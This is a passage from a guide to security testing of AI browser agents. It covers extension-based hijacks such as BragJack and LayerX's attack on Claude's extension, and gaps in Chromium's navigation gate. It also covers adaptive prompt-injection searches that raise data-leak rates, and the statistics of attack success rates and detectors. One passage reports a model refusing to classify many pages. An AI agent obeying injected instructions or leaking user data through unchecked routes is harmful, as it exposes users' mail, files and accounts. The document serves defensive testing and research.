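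They also have a practical reason to ask for a demonstration. A recording of stolen canary data is much quicker to judge than several pages on what might happen if an injection worked, and anyone can ask a model to write those pages. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had received more outside reports of Chrome bugs than in the whole of 2025. Sorting one report used to take between five minutes and more than half an hour. In Google's wider bounty programme, duplicate reports are running at 15 times the 2023 number and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, which links both changes to AI.

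The comparison with renderers also has a weakness. An attacker who controls a renderer can make it do anything the process can do, but an injected planner is still a trained model and may never propose the action that a simulation substitutes for its own.

Whether a check counts as a security boundary depends largely on what the maker has promised. Parker's promise for Chrome covers a compromised agent, so a tester who feeds in hostile proposals and gets an action onto an unapproved origin has shown the promise to be false. That should count as a vulnerability even without a working injection, just as a sandbox escape counts without a working attack on the renderer. If the maker has made no promise about a compromised agent, the same finding is a design weakness. Users and companies choosing a product would still want to know about it, but the researcher shouldn't describe it as a theft.

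Outsiders will find the simulation hard to do properly. The obvious shortcut, typing the attacker's instruction as though the user wanted it, is suitable only for checks that ignore the user's goal, such as the list of sensitive sites. The critic compares each action with that goal, so it would approve actions it might have blocked in a real attack.

### Does an attack by an installed extension count?

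In September 2026 Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which a malicious extension takks control of a browser's AI agent. The attacks exploit a design that Ankura (2026) describes, in which the agent has a "brain" (the model on the maker's website) and a "body" (the part of the browser that acts). The body obeys messages from trusted pages, and the extension sends its own messages through the same channel that those pages use. Weizman calls this prompt forcing. The agent receives the attacker's prompt as a legitimate request, whereas a prompt injection relies on the model mistaking page content for instructions.

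Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* emphasises that the user has to install the extension first. According to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), the extension used ordinary permissions to change pages and a Chrome feature for modifying network requests.

| Product | Check that failed | Outcome |
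|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | The browser accepted commands from the Gemini page after the extension had changed it | Local files, page contents and screenshots exposed; possible access to camera and microphone |
| Comet | The agent trusted a Perplexity test domain with weaker protection than the main site | The agent summarised the test account's emails and sent the summary to another address |
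| Edge with Copilot | A timing flaw in the switch between its "Think" and "Do" modes | The attacker's prompt ran as an action |
| Opera Neon | The agent accepted the extension's commands as its own | The agent could act on websites and send out data |
| Claude in Chrome | A trusted marketing page could pass prompts to the side panel | The attacker's prompts reached the agent |

Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* contains the best case against counting attacks by extensions on the agent as security bugs. Extensions are supposed to reach user data when the user has granted permission, and an extension with access to a site may read and change everything on it, including the site's security settings. Getting a user to install a bad extension isn't a bug in Chromium unless the attacker bypasses the normal installation process. If an extension already has permission to read the user's email,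 it gains little by asking the agent to read it. Under the March 2025 bounty rules, Google didn't pay the full reward for a bug that required an extension, which is consistent with this view.

The same FAQ also contains the best case for counting these checks as security boundaries. If an extension can reach data without the appropriate permission, that is a security bug. Chromium's developers let an extension read local files only if the user has turned on a separate setting or shared the files with it, and they class other ways of reading files as possible vulnerabilities. Even the "debugger" permission, which lets an extension automate any website, isn't meant to let it control the browser's own settings. In Chrome, the user had agreed to let the extension change pages, but BragJack used that permission to access local files without the user's agreement.

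LayerX, another security company, provided a stronger example by attacking Claude's extension. IANS Research's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that any extension could inject instructions, even one without special permissions. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, LayerX used an extension that declared no permissions to get Claude to summarise private Gmail messages and share a file from Google Drive.

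"No permissions" may be a little misleading. According to Chromium, an extension can leave its list of permissions empty and still run a script on particular sites, and Chrome notifies the user of that access at installation. The weakness was that Claude's extension trusted any script running on claude.ai. If LayerX's extension ran its script this way, the user had given it access to claude.ai, which is much narrower than access to Gmail and Drive.

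The argument for counting such attacks is stronger, at least when the agent gives the extension something its own permissions don't. Google and Microsoft have acted on it by assigning public vulnerability numbers to the BragJack flaws in their browsers, and the five reports together earned $20,500, according to Xakep. The Chrome flaw, which seems to be the one Unit 42 had reported earlier, received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

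Which company a researcher should notify depends on whose software contains the faulty check. Chromium's developers accept bug reports for extensions bundled with the browser but not for other companies' extensions, so a flaw in Claude in Chrome should be reported to Anthropic, even when the attack takes place in Chrome.

A tester can avoid much of the argument by giving the test extension as few permissions as possible. An extension that can change pages on every site could have read the canary email without the agent, so the leak proves little. If the extension has access only to the assistant's own site and the email still leaks, the extra access must have come from the agent.

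## Testing checks that are written in code

A tester doesn't need a success rate to judge a deterministic check, because repeating the same test gives the same result. If a maker promises that the agent can't open a blocked site, a single run in which the agent opens one disproves the promise. The hard part is finding an input or state in which the check fails, or an unchecked way to reach the site.

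### The rule that every access needs a check

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may reach a piece of data. Anderson set three conditions: programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the second condition a general design principle in 1975 and called it complete mediation. They also advised designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the permission may have changed since.

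For an agentic browser, an access is a page loading in the agent's tab or the agent acting on a page. Complete mediation then becomes four invariants:

- No page loads in the agent's tab unless the navigation gate has allowed its final address.
- No click or typed text reaches an origin that the gate hasn't allowed.
- A permission applies only to the origin and the task it was meant for.
- If the gate can't reach a verdict, the agent doesn't go ahead.

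The first invariant refers to the final address because a server can redirect the browser after the gate has approved a link.

For the second, a tester has to decide how to treat frames. In tests saved in November 2025, the agent clicks at a screen position inside a frame from another origin, and the developers expect the click to work (Chromium, 2025). The June 2026 engine checks the address of the outer page before an action, so approval for a shop's page may also cover a click on an advertisement inside it. A tester who counts that click as a violation needs to show that the maker promised to prevent it. Parker's promise about unrelated origins might cover the click, but only if Google counts the frame's origin as well as the page's.

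A tester can also apply complete mediation by looking for actions that the code exempts from checks. In the June engine, the code for each type of action specifies whether it needs an address check on the current page, and Chromium carries out the exempt types without one. A tester should list the exempt types and find a reason for each. For example, opening a new address might not need a check on the old page, but typing would.

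Calling code can also bypass a check. According to a comment in one version of Chromium's site policy header, programmers should use a class called ActorPolicyChecker "instead of calling this directly". The compiler doesn't enforce comments, so it is worth searching for direct calls. The June engine contains one, but by then the function took the company-policy checker as an input, so the call doesn't skip that policy.

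### Replacing the planner with a script

An ordinary test of an agent combines two questions, whether the model proposes a harmful action and whether the rest of the product stops it. If the model doesn't try to click a link to a blocked site, the test doesn't show whether the code would have blocked the click.

A scripted planner replaces the model in the test. The tester writes a fixed list of actions, such as opening an address and clicking element 12, and passes it to the harness at the point where the planner's proposals normally arrive. The harness and browser then handle the actions as usual. Anyone can repeat the test, and a failure can't be due to variation in the model's output.

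In *execution_engine_browsertest.cc* (Chromium, 2025), Chromium's developers test their agent by starting a real browser, loading a small test page, building a request to click one of its links and handing the request to the agent's task. They put an invented host, blocked.example.com, on the blocklist. They also make every host name point to the test machine, so the agent can "visit" example.com without traffic leaving the computer.

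Actions that arrive together can affect one another because some carry permission for an origin, and the June engine grants all of those permissions before it carries out the first action. If a script clicks a link to domain B and then opens B directly, the action that opens B may already have given permission for the click. Sending the click by itself, in a new task, avoids this.

A researcher can build Chromium and run a scripted planner without Google's help, whereas testing a closed product this way usually requires access from its maker. But a test with a scripted planner skips any check that runs before a proposed action reaches the browser, possibly including Chrome's critic, so the real product may still block a harmful action that gets through in the test.

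### Testing the gate alone, then the whole browser

The easiest first step is to test the gate alone. The tester gives it an address and a session state and reads the verdict. These tests are fast, so they can cover many addresses.

In Chromium (2025), *safety_list_unittest.cc* tests the list that allows or blocks moves from one site to another. It contains 11 pairs of addresses with the correct answer for each. For instance, a rule for moves from a.com to b.com shouldn't match a move from a.com to c.com or from c.com to b.com. Some rules include subdomains or apply to every site. Two cases have "protocol" in their names, but all the addresses use https and none specifies a port, so these cases don't show whether a rule written without a scheme also matches plain http.

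The tester then runs the same cases through the whole browser with the scripted planner and compares the results.

| Correct verdict | Gate alone | Whole browser | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuses | Page opens | The route skips the gate, the gate received different information, or the browser ignored the verdict |
| Refuse | Allows | Page opens | The rule is wrong or the list lacks an entry |
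| Refuse | Allows | Page doesn't open | Another check covers for a faulty gate |
| Allow | Allows | Page doesn't open | Another check refused, or the test page is broken |

The third row is easy to miss, because a tester who ran only the whole browser would record a pass.

A test also has to confirm that the browser refused for the right reason, since a broken link would keep the agent off a blocked site too. Chromium's browser tests use one result code when a click is refused because of the page the agent is on, and another when the browser stops the navigation that the click started. In one test on new origins, the agent clicks a link that should work, then a link to the new origin. The developers run this test with the gate on and with it off. The second click fails only when the gate is on, so the gate must have stopped it.

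### A matrix of 24 cases

Testing every address and every state is impossible, so testers divide them into classes and try one example of each. Suppose an invented browser has these rules:

- The agent may move freely within an origin.
- The user must approve an ordinary new origin once per task.
- The user must approve a sensitive site, such as a bank, on every visit.
- The agent may never open a blocked site, even if the user approved it before an administrator added it to the list.

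A navigation can start in three ways: the planner writes an address, the agent clicks a link, or a script on the page triggers it. There are four classes of destination and two session states (the user has or has not already approved the destination in this task). That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cases.

The rules don't depend on how the navigation starts, so the correct verdict is the same for all three. The table gives those verdicts and the results of an imaginary test of pages that navigate by themselves.

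| Destination | Approved earlier in the task? | Correct verdict | Result when the page moves by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin | No | Allow | Opens |
| Same origin | Yes | Allow | Opens |
| Ordinary new origin | No | Ask | Opens without asking |
| Ordinary new origin | Yes | Allow | Opens |
| Sensitive site | No | Ask | Opens without asking |
| Sensitive site | Yes | Ask | Opens without asking |
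| Blocked site | No | Refuse | Opens |
| Blocked site | Yes | Refuse | Opens |

A script also stands in for the user. It should refuse any prompt during the navigation under test, because if it approves, the page opens whether or not the browser asked. One of Chromium's tests has this weakness. The script approves a new origin and the agent goes there, but the developers expect the same result with the gate off, so the test would still pass if the prompt never appeared. A matching test in which the user refuses makes up for this.

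The total number of passes can be misleading, so testers should report which cases failed. A browser with no gate would pass nine of the 24 cases, because the correct verdict in those nine is "allow". A browser that refused every navigation would pass the six cases for blocked sites.

Real products can have good reasons to treat the three routes differently. In one Chromium test, the stand-in user would refuse bar.com if asked, but the scripted planner opens bar.com directly and the browser allows it. The agent then returns to foo.com and clicks a link to bar.com, which the browser also allows. In a new task, the same click fails, because Chromium had treated the planner's instruction as permission for bar.com only during the first task. A tester who applied the invented browser's rules to Chromium would wrongly report the first step as a failure. The tester should therefore base the correct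 verdicts on the product's own design and write them down before running any tests.

In an August 2025 copy of the engine's header, Chromium explains that the set of allowed origins also applies to navigations started by web content. The June 2026 engine also passes this check the origin that started the navigation, so whether it allows a navigation to an approved origin may now depend on which origin started it.

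### Tracing a mismatch

Suppose the tester first notices the failure in the row for a blocked site with no earlier approval. The page navigated to the blocked site by itself, and the site opened.

The tester first confirms that the page loaded by checking the blocked site's server log and the address shown in the agent's tab. Next, the tester gives the gate the same address and session state directly. The gate blocks the address, so the rule and the blocklist are working.

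The browser's own log narrows down what happened in between. If the log shows that the gate refused, the browser didn't enforce the refusal. If it shows that the gate gave permission, the gate must have received a different address or state. In this example, the log has no entry from the gate, so the gate probably never ran.

The other rows support that explanation. All five navigations that should have stopped went ahead, including those to sites that aren't on the blocklist. The other three navigations passed, but they would have opened even without a gate.

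The tester still doesn't know why the gate didn't run. The test page had waited two seconds after the agent's click before navigating. When the tester changes the page to navigate immediately, the gate blocks the navigation. The invented browser evidently calls its gate only while the agent is carrying out an action, and in the earlier test the click was over before the page navigated.

The tester should therefore report that the gate doesn't cover navigations between actions. Reporting that the blocklist doesn't work would send the developers to the wrong code. They could fix the fault by keeping the gate active in the agent's tab for the whole task.

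Timing can also spoil a test of a working check. Chromium's developers wanted to test whether a frame could launch another program, such as an email client, while the agent was working. They explain in a comment that the agent couldn't just click a button to create the frame, because it would have finished before the browser looked for an active task. Their test instead has the agent follow a link to a page that makes the launch request.

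### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Invariant that exposes it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked route | Every page load in the agent's tab follows a verdict from the gate | Reach one destination by every route on the check map |
| A change between check and action | The agent acts on the same page that the gate approved | Change the page while the check is running |
| Two readings of one address | The gate judges the same destination that the browser opens | Compare the gate's record with the browser's final origin |
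| Allowing on error | Without a verdict, the agent doesn't go ahead | Remove, damage or delay each input to the gate |

#### A change between check and action

Security researchers call this fault time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A test in *execution_engine_unittest.cc* (Chromium, 2025) tells the agent to click on a localhost page, then moves the tab to localhost on port 8000 before the click happens. The host is the same but the origin is different, so the engine should abandon the click.

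That comparison can't detect a change within one origin. If a shop replaces its cart page with its account settings, the origin stays the same, but the click might now do something else. Other checks catch some of these changes. In the tests saved in November 2025, a click fails if it targets a page that the tab has already left, or if something covers the button the agent is trying to press. In the second case, neither the button nor the thing covering it receives the click.

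After the engine compares the origins, it prepares the click and updates the display before it clicks, so a tester should also try changing the page during those steps. By August 2026, Chromium had a test with both "toctou" and "popup" in its file name, which suggests that the developers were considering windows that appear at the wrong moment.

#### Two readings of one address

A gate might compare an address as text while the network code first converts it to a standard form. If the two get different hosts from the same address, the gate can approve one site while the browser opens another. The safest design is to interpret the address once and pass the result to every component.

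A deliberate mismatch in Chromium shows why testers need to know which form each check uses. A site can sandbox a page so that it has an ordinary web address but an opaque origin, which matches no other origin. When the user approves such a page, the June engine stores the approval under the ordinary origin it came from. The developers say in a comment that this goes against Chromium's security guidance, but that asking users to tell opaque origins apart would confuse them. A tester can check how far the approval extends by approving the sandboxed page and then opening an ordinary page from the same site.

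#### Allowing on error

Developers sometimes choose to let the agent act when part of a check is missing. In *site_policy_browsertest.cc* (Chromium, 2025), the agent can act if the blocklist hasn't loaded, and the test for this is called "FailOpen". But the agent can't act if the user has turned off Safe Browsing, even on a site from the allow list.

The first result is for a blocklist service that is present but has no list, so it doesn't conflict with revision 79f7967 of the site policy, which refuses when the service itself is missing. A map with a single row for "blocklist unavailable" would combine these two cases.

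"FailOpen" is a decision the developers have written down, so a report that only repeats it adds nothing. It would be worth reporting if an attacker could stop the list from loading.

Researchers should test damaged lists separately. When Chromium's safety list contains one valid entry and one malformed entry, the parser discards both. A single typing error in a list of moves to block therefore removes every block on it, and the decision passes to the next check. The same error in a list of allowed moves makes the browser stricter.

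### Chromium's tests as regression tests

A regression test is one that developers keep and run again after each change, so that an old fault can't return unnoticed. The main browser tests for Chromium's agent cover many of the routes on the check map.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The agent clicks a link to a blocked site | The browser stops the navigation |
| The agent clicks a link that redirects to a blocked site | The browser stops the navigation |
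| A page prerenders a blocked site during a task | The browser cancels the prerendering |
| The task begins on a blocked site | The browser refuses the agent's first click |
| The agent clicks a link that would open an email program | The browser stops the navigation |
| The user takes over and follows a link to a blocked site | The page opens |
| The user refuses a new origin | The browser stops the navigation |

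The sixth row resolves a question from the check map, since the blocklist is meant to apply only while the agent is working. A blocked page that opens after the user takes over therefore isn't a finding. A natural next case would be to have the agent resume on that page, where the fourth row suggests that the browser should refuse the agent's first click.

Another pair of tests covers links that would normally open a new tab. In that version, Chromium loaded them in the existing tab because the agent couldn't yet handle several tabs. The June 2026 engine can open a new tab or window when the agent's current action requires one, so a passing test for the old behaviour doesn't show whether the gate covers the new tab.

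Tests can also move or disappear. In June 2026, Chromium had separate test files for the site policy, the safety lists, the navigation throttle and the record of allowed origins. By August, the tests for the site policy were gone from the folder. A researcher who relies on them should find out where they went and whether they cover the same cases.

### What a clean result does not prove

A passing result applies only to the configuration tested. Chromium's tests turn on features that may be off in a user's browser. In one test, where the developers have disabled the safety checks, the correct result is that the agent is allowed to act on a blocklisted site. Passing every test therefore doesn't mean that the safety checks were on.

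Most of the lists in these tests are invented too, so a pass can't show that Google's list contains a particular bank.

Some tests also replace parts of the browser with stand-ins. In the engine's unit tests, a fake page reports success for every action it receives. These tests can show whether the engine sent or withheld a click, but not whether a real page would have received it correctly.

A matrix covers only the classes that the tester thought of. The 24 cases contain no frames, new tabs or links to other programs. A tester can search more widely by having a program generate random sequences of actions and page changes and check the four invariants after each step. If a sequence fails, the tester can reduce it to the steps needed to cause the failure and add it to the regression tests. However many sequences the program runs, it won't reveal a route that the generator can't produce.

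The user can also come to harm when the gate works perfectly. If the user approves a shop, a review containing injected instructions on that shop's page might get the agent to order the wrong item. Every page load and click would be on an approved origin, so all four invariants would hold. The critic, the confirmation prompt or the planner itself would have to prevent the order.

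## Testing checks that rely on a model, and measuring the results

A model-based check can stop an attack in one run and miss the same attack in the next, so a single refusal proves little. Testers have to repeat the attack and report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which a defined harmful result occurred. The rate depends on how the tester defined the harm, how hard the attacker tried and how many runs there were, so a percentage reported without those details is close to useless.

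### Deciding what counts before the first run

The tester should define the harmful result before the first run, because it's easy to change one's mind about borderline cases afterwards. It also helps to record how far each attack got. For example, a tester might plant an injection in a review on a test shop, ask the agent 200 times to summarise the reviews, and count a run as harmful if an invented customer number reaches the attacker's server.

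| Stage | Evidence | Runs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the injected text | The harness log, or an answer that repeats a harmless marker placed beside the text | 160 |
| The model followed the instruction | The answer or plan pursues the attacker's aim | 24 |
| The model proposed the harmful action | The action appears in the log | 20 |
| A check blocked the action | The log shows a refusal, or the user saw a prompt | 15 |
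| The harm occurred | The customer number is in the attacker's server log | 5 |

The attack success rate is 2.5% (5 of 200 runs). In 40 of those runs, the text never reached the model, so they don't test whether the model resists it. The checks missed 5 of 20 harmful actions, a failure rate of 25%. The overall success rate is low mainly because the model usually ignored the review, and the rate could rise quickly if the attacker found more persuasive wording.

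In a closed product, the tester may see only the agent's answer and the server log. The middle rows should then stay blank.

Testers often skip the first row. An agent may read a page as markup, plain text, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and an injection can disappear when the harness converts one format into another. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked that every injection in their test set survived in four such views. In Iqbal's test of INTACT, the defence that plans one page element at a time, the planner reached the attack on only 1,031 of 1,091 pages.

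The definition of a successful attack can also be too strict. Wang and colleagues counted only exact matches as leaks and treated partial leaks as failed attacks, so their reported attack success rates are probably too low.

Some runs don't fit any category. When Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages as safe or attacked, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of them. The model falsely flagged 20% to 24% of clean pages if refusals count as alarms, and 7% to 9% if they are left out. Either choice is defensible, but the tester has to make it in advance and report the number of refusals.

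### Fixed attacks, automated search and attackers who adapt

The simplest test uses a fixed set of injections. It takes little effort to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model on a published set, and real attackers rewrite whatever fails. An automated search is closer to what real attackers do, because a program generates variations, runs them against the agent and builds on the ones that come closest to working. An adaptive attacker goes further and designs the attack around a particular defence.

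Wang and colleagues compared the first two approaches on open-source browsers, running each pairing of a private page and a destination 100 times. They started with hand-written injections, then ran a search in which one model rewrote the injected text and another scored each attempt and explained why it had failed.

For the browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average leak rate on imitation Reddit pages rose from 20% to 54%. When the private data came from a staff recruitment site, the rate rose from 3% to 49%, so a tester who used only the hand-written injections would have thought that pairing was nearly safe.

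Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, found a larger gap. Their benchmark extends BrowseSafe, an earlier set of 14,719 pages. It has 38,675 pairs, each made up of an attacked page and a clean copy. The researchers collected most of the injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

For the adaptive test, the researchers gave seven models 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, a second model studied the agent's behaviour and a third revised the attack, for up to 64 attempts in all. The researchers used a fixed test of the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox to determine whether the attack had worked. The table shows five of the models.

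| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, where the goal was to change the answer | Adapted, where the goal was to change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

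The fixed test also ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 in that test but failed about twice as often once the attacks adapted. The last column matters most for a report to a maker such as Google, which doesn't normally treat a changed answer as a vulnerability.

These success rates come from a sandbox, not from shipped browsers, which have checks that the sandbox lacked. The attacker also had detailed feedback on the agent's behaviour. Real attackers can get some of that feedback by running the same product themselves, but a closed product may hide the rest.

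The table also compares one attempt with up to 64, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts. Iqbal's results suggest that repetition alone can greatly raise the success rate. When he tested an ordinary planner, 294 of the 1,091 attacks failed. He reran 20 of those twice each without changing them, and 18 worked at least once. If the other failures behaved the same way, an attacker with three tries would succeed on about 97% of the pages. A fair test of adaptation would therefore include a control that repeats the original injection as many times as the adaptive attacker may try.

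#### A search inside the browser

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a search that runs in the browser. A model writes a page that contains an injection, and the agent processes the page in a new tab. A script watches a link that the agent has no reason to click, so a click means that the attack worked. The model receives the result either way and writes another page. The click is a good signal because nobody has to interpret the agent's answer, but it misses attacks that only distort a summary.

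The paper's percentages are much less useful, because they aren't evidence about any real browser. According to the abstract, even the best products failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round. But the body of the paper calls these figures "illustrative" and "projected", and says the test agent was an in-house simulation. The formula meant to describe the trend also gives about 50% by the third round, while the results table shows 0% to 8% for the same products.

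### How many runs are enough

An attack that fails in all 100 runs could still have a true success rate of about 3%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 runs, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so any lower rate is still plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a success.

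Wang and colleagues tested each pairing of pages only three times on Comet and Atlas. Zero leaks in three runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The totals over 150 runs are more informative, but they still don't support a ranking, because the difference between Comet's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be chance.

When there are some successes, the tester should report a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages. With *p̂* as the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

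(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the five leaks in 200 runs at the test shop, this gives a range of 1.1% to 5.7%. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.3% to 4.7%. It also fails when there are no successes, because it gives a range from zero to zero.

The checks' failure rate in the same example is much less certain. They missed 5 of 20 harmful actions, and the interval runs from 11% to 47%. The tester could narrow the interval by using a scripted planner to send the checks more harmful actions, provided the checks don't depend on context that the script leaves out.

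All of these calculations assume independent runs. Running ten injections 20 times each is less informative than running 200 different injections once each, because one unusually good injection could account for every success. The tester should report results for each injection as well as the total.

#### From one run to months of use

An attack success rate that looks small for one run can be serious for someone who uses the agent every day. If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at each exposure, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent exposures is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per exposure, it is almost 10%. Vardanyan argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account.

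Repeated exposures to an attack may not be independent. If an attack always works on 1% of users and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but a user who resisted it once will resist it every time. Repeating each attack in the same configuration helps to show whether the outcome varies between attempts.

### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Testers need to measure how often a separate check misses the attacks that fool the planner, because its miss rate across all attacks isn't enough to work out how many get past both. Suppose 20% of attacks fool the planner and the check misses 5% of all attacks. Then 1% get past both if the failures are independent, but 5% do if every attack that the check misses also fools the planner. In the second case, the check misses a quarter of the attacks that fool the planner.

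Checks often fail on the same attacks. Chen and colleagues gave the small model GPT-OSS 20B the same pages as markup, as plain text and as an accessibility tree. Going by their published figures, it missed about 26% of the attacks in markup, 38% in plain text and 26% in the accessibility tree. If these misses were independent, the model would have missed less than 3% of the attacks in all three formats, but it missed 12%.

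The adaptive attacks showed a similar pattern. If the seven models had failed independently, their separate attack success rates imply that attacks would have succeeded against all seven on about 12% of the tasks. The actual figure was 28%, even though the program adapted its attacks to each model separately. The highest possible figure was 31%, the success rate against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than the attack success rate against it suggests, if the same kinds of task defeat both models.

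Asking the planner itself to look for attacks also has limits. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked about it separately. A check based on those answers could have caught these attacks, but it would have missed the other 26%.

A check that receives different information from the planner may be less likely to fail when the planner does, which is a good reason to keep page text away from Chrome's critic. A tester would still have to measure how often the critic approves actions from a planner that has been fooled.

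### False alarms

Testers need clean pages as well as attacked ones, because a detector that flags every page would catch every attack but be useless. The table gives the range of results across page views for Chen and colleagues and across types of site for Wang and colleagues. The first three miss rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm figures.

| Detector | Attacked pages missed | Clean pages flagged | Tested by |
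|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3–4% | 14–15% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20–23% | 4–5% | Chen and colleagues |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2–8% | 1–7% | Chen and colleagues |
| BrowseSafe (the 2025 detector) | 41–64% | 7–39% | Wang and colleagues |
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% | Wang and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of their page pairs and tested it on another 9,175. It did better than the large models and costs much less to run, but its training and test pages came from the same collection process, which gave it an advantage. The older BrowseSafe detector did badly on another team's pages, so BrowseSafe-Guard also needs to be tested on pages that another team collected.

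The collection process may also make every detector look better than it is. Chen and colleagues asked three models twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page only if at least four of the six answers were yes. Injections that models tend to overlook were therefore less likely to get into the benchmark.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. BrowseSafe-Guard, when used on page markup, catches 98% of attacks and falsely flags 1.35% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, it would raise 98 correct alarms and about 1,350 false ones in 100,000 pages, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

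How much a false alarm disrupts the user depends on what the agent does next. If it stops, a 20-page task has about a 24% chance of being interrupted needlessly, or about 95% at GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate. These estimates treat the pages as independent, and clean pages on ordinary sites may be easier to classify than those in the benchmark. Testers should therefore run complete tasks without any attack and count how many the agent still finishes.

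### What two defences cost in completed tasks

Wang and colleagues did this for SOPGuard, their own defence. SOPGuard records the origin of everything the agent reads and tracks it as the agent summarises or combines the data. Before the agent types text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's origin. If they differ, it asks the user to approve the action. The comparison is deterministic, but a model decides which earlier data the text came from.

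With SOPGuard added to BrowserOS, no data crossed without a prompt to the user in the main tests. A user who approves every prompt would still lose the data, though the researchers count that as an authorised transfer. They also tried injections designed to make the model attribute the text to the wrong page. Hand-written injections had almost no effect on 100 test cases. An automated search made many more attempts but raised the leak rate only slightly.

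The researchers ran ordinary tasks five times with and without SOPGuard. On three general benchmarks, the average score never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points with SOPGuard, and each task took about 2% to 6% longer. They found no statistically significant loss, but five runs could easily miss a small one. BrowserOS completed only 16% to 53% of the general tasks without SOPGuard, so the tests don't measure how the defence would affect a more capable agent. The agent completed all 100 of the researchers' own tasks across several sites, both with and without SOPGuard.

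INTACT's drawbacks are harder to judge. Iqbal's main comparison of attacks uses two different outcomes, because a harmful step that would go ahead under the ordinary planner becomes a request for consent under INTACT. Iqbal also told the model to act as if an attacker had compromised it, so the ordinary planner's 73.1% isn't the rate at which a model would normally obey an attacker.

The 3.7% loss of functionality is the share of tasks on which a model acting as judge rated only the ordinary planner's choice of page elements as suitable. INTACT didn't carry out any of the steps, so the figure doesn't measure task completion. The same judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's.

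Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version. About 10% of ordinary tasks would have triggered a consent request, often because of a cookie notice.

### When a model is the judge

Testers often use a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because there can be thousands of transcripts to read. The judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate, and they matter most when successes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes would report about 29, nearly three times the true number.

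If the tester knows both error rates, a simple correction is possible:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of successes recognised − false-positive rate)

Here that is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the attempts themselves without seeing the judge's verdicts. When there are only a few reported successes, they should check them all. They also need to read some of the reported failures to find attacks that the judge missed.

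A judge model may share the weaknesses of the model it judges. In Iqbal's test of functionality, the same model made the plans and assessed them. It also left about a third of each planner's plans undecided, usually because the answer depended on a later page. A tester who left those plans out would be reporting on an easier set of tasks.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Chen and colleagues kept a clean page in their benchmark only if it was judged harmless in every view, apparently by Claude Sonnet 5. When they later gave Sonnet 5 a standard prompt for detecting injections, it flagged 21% to 28% of the clean test pages.

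When the harm leaves a trace, such as an entry in a server log or an order in a test account, checking for that trace is better than using a model as a judge. A model judge is more useful for the earlier stages, such as deciding whether a summary reflects the attacker's aim. The judge should see the agent's output with any injected text clearly separated, since that text could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

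### Testing again after a model update

A maker can replace the model on its server without changing the browser's version number, so a rate measured last month may describe a model that users no longer have. The tester should run the same set of attacks before and after every long test. If the results differ noticeably, the runs in between may have come from two different models.

Small samples make changes hard to detect. Suppose an attack worked in 5 of 200 runs before an update and 12 of 200 afterwards. The success rate more than doubled, but a difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten even if the update had no effect. Using the same pages and injections in both tests helps, because the tester can see which cases changed.

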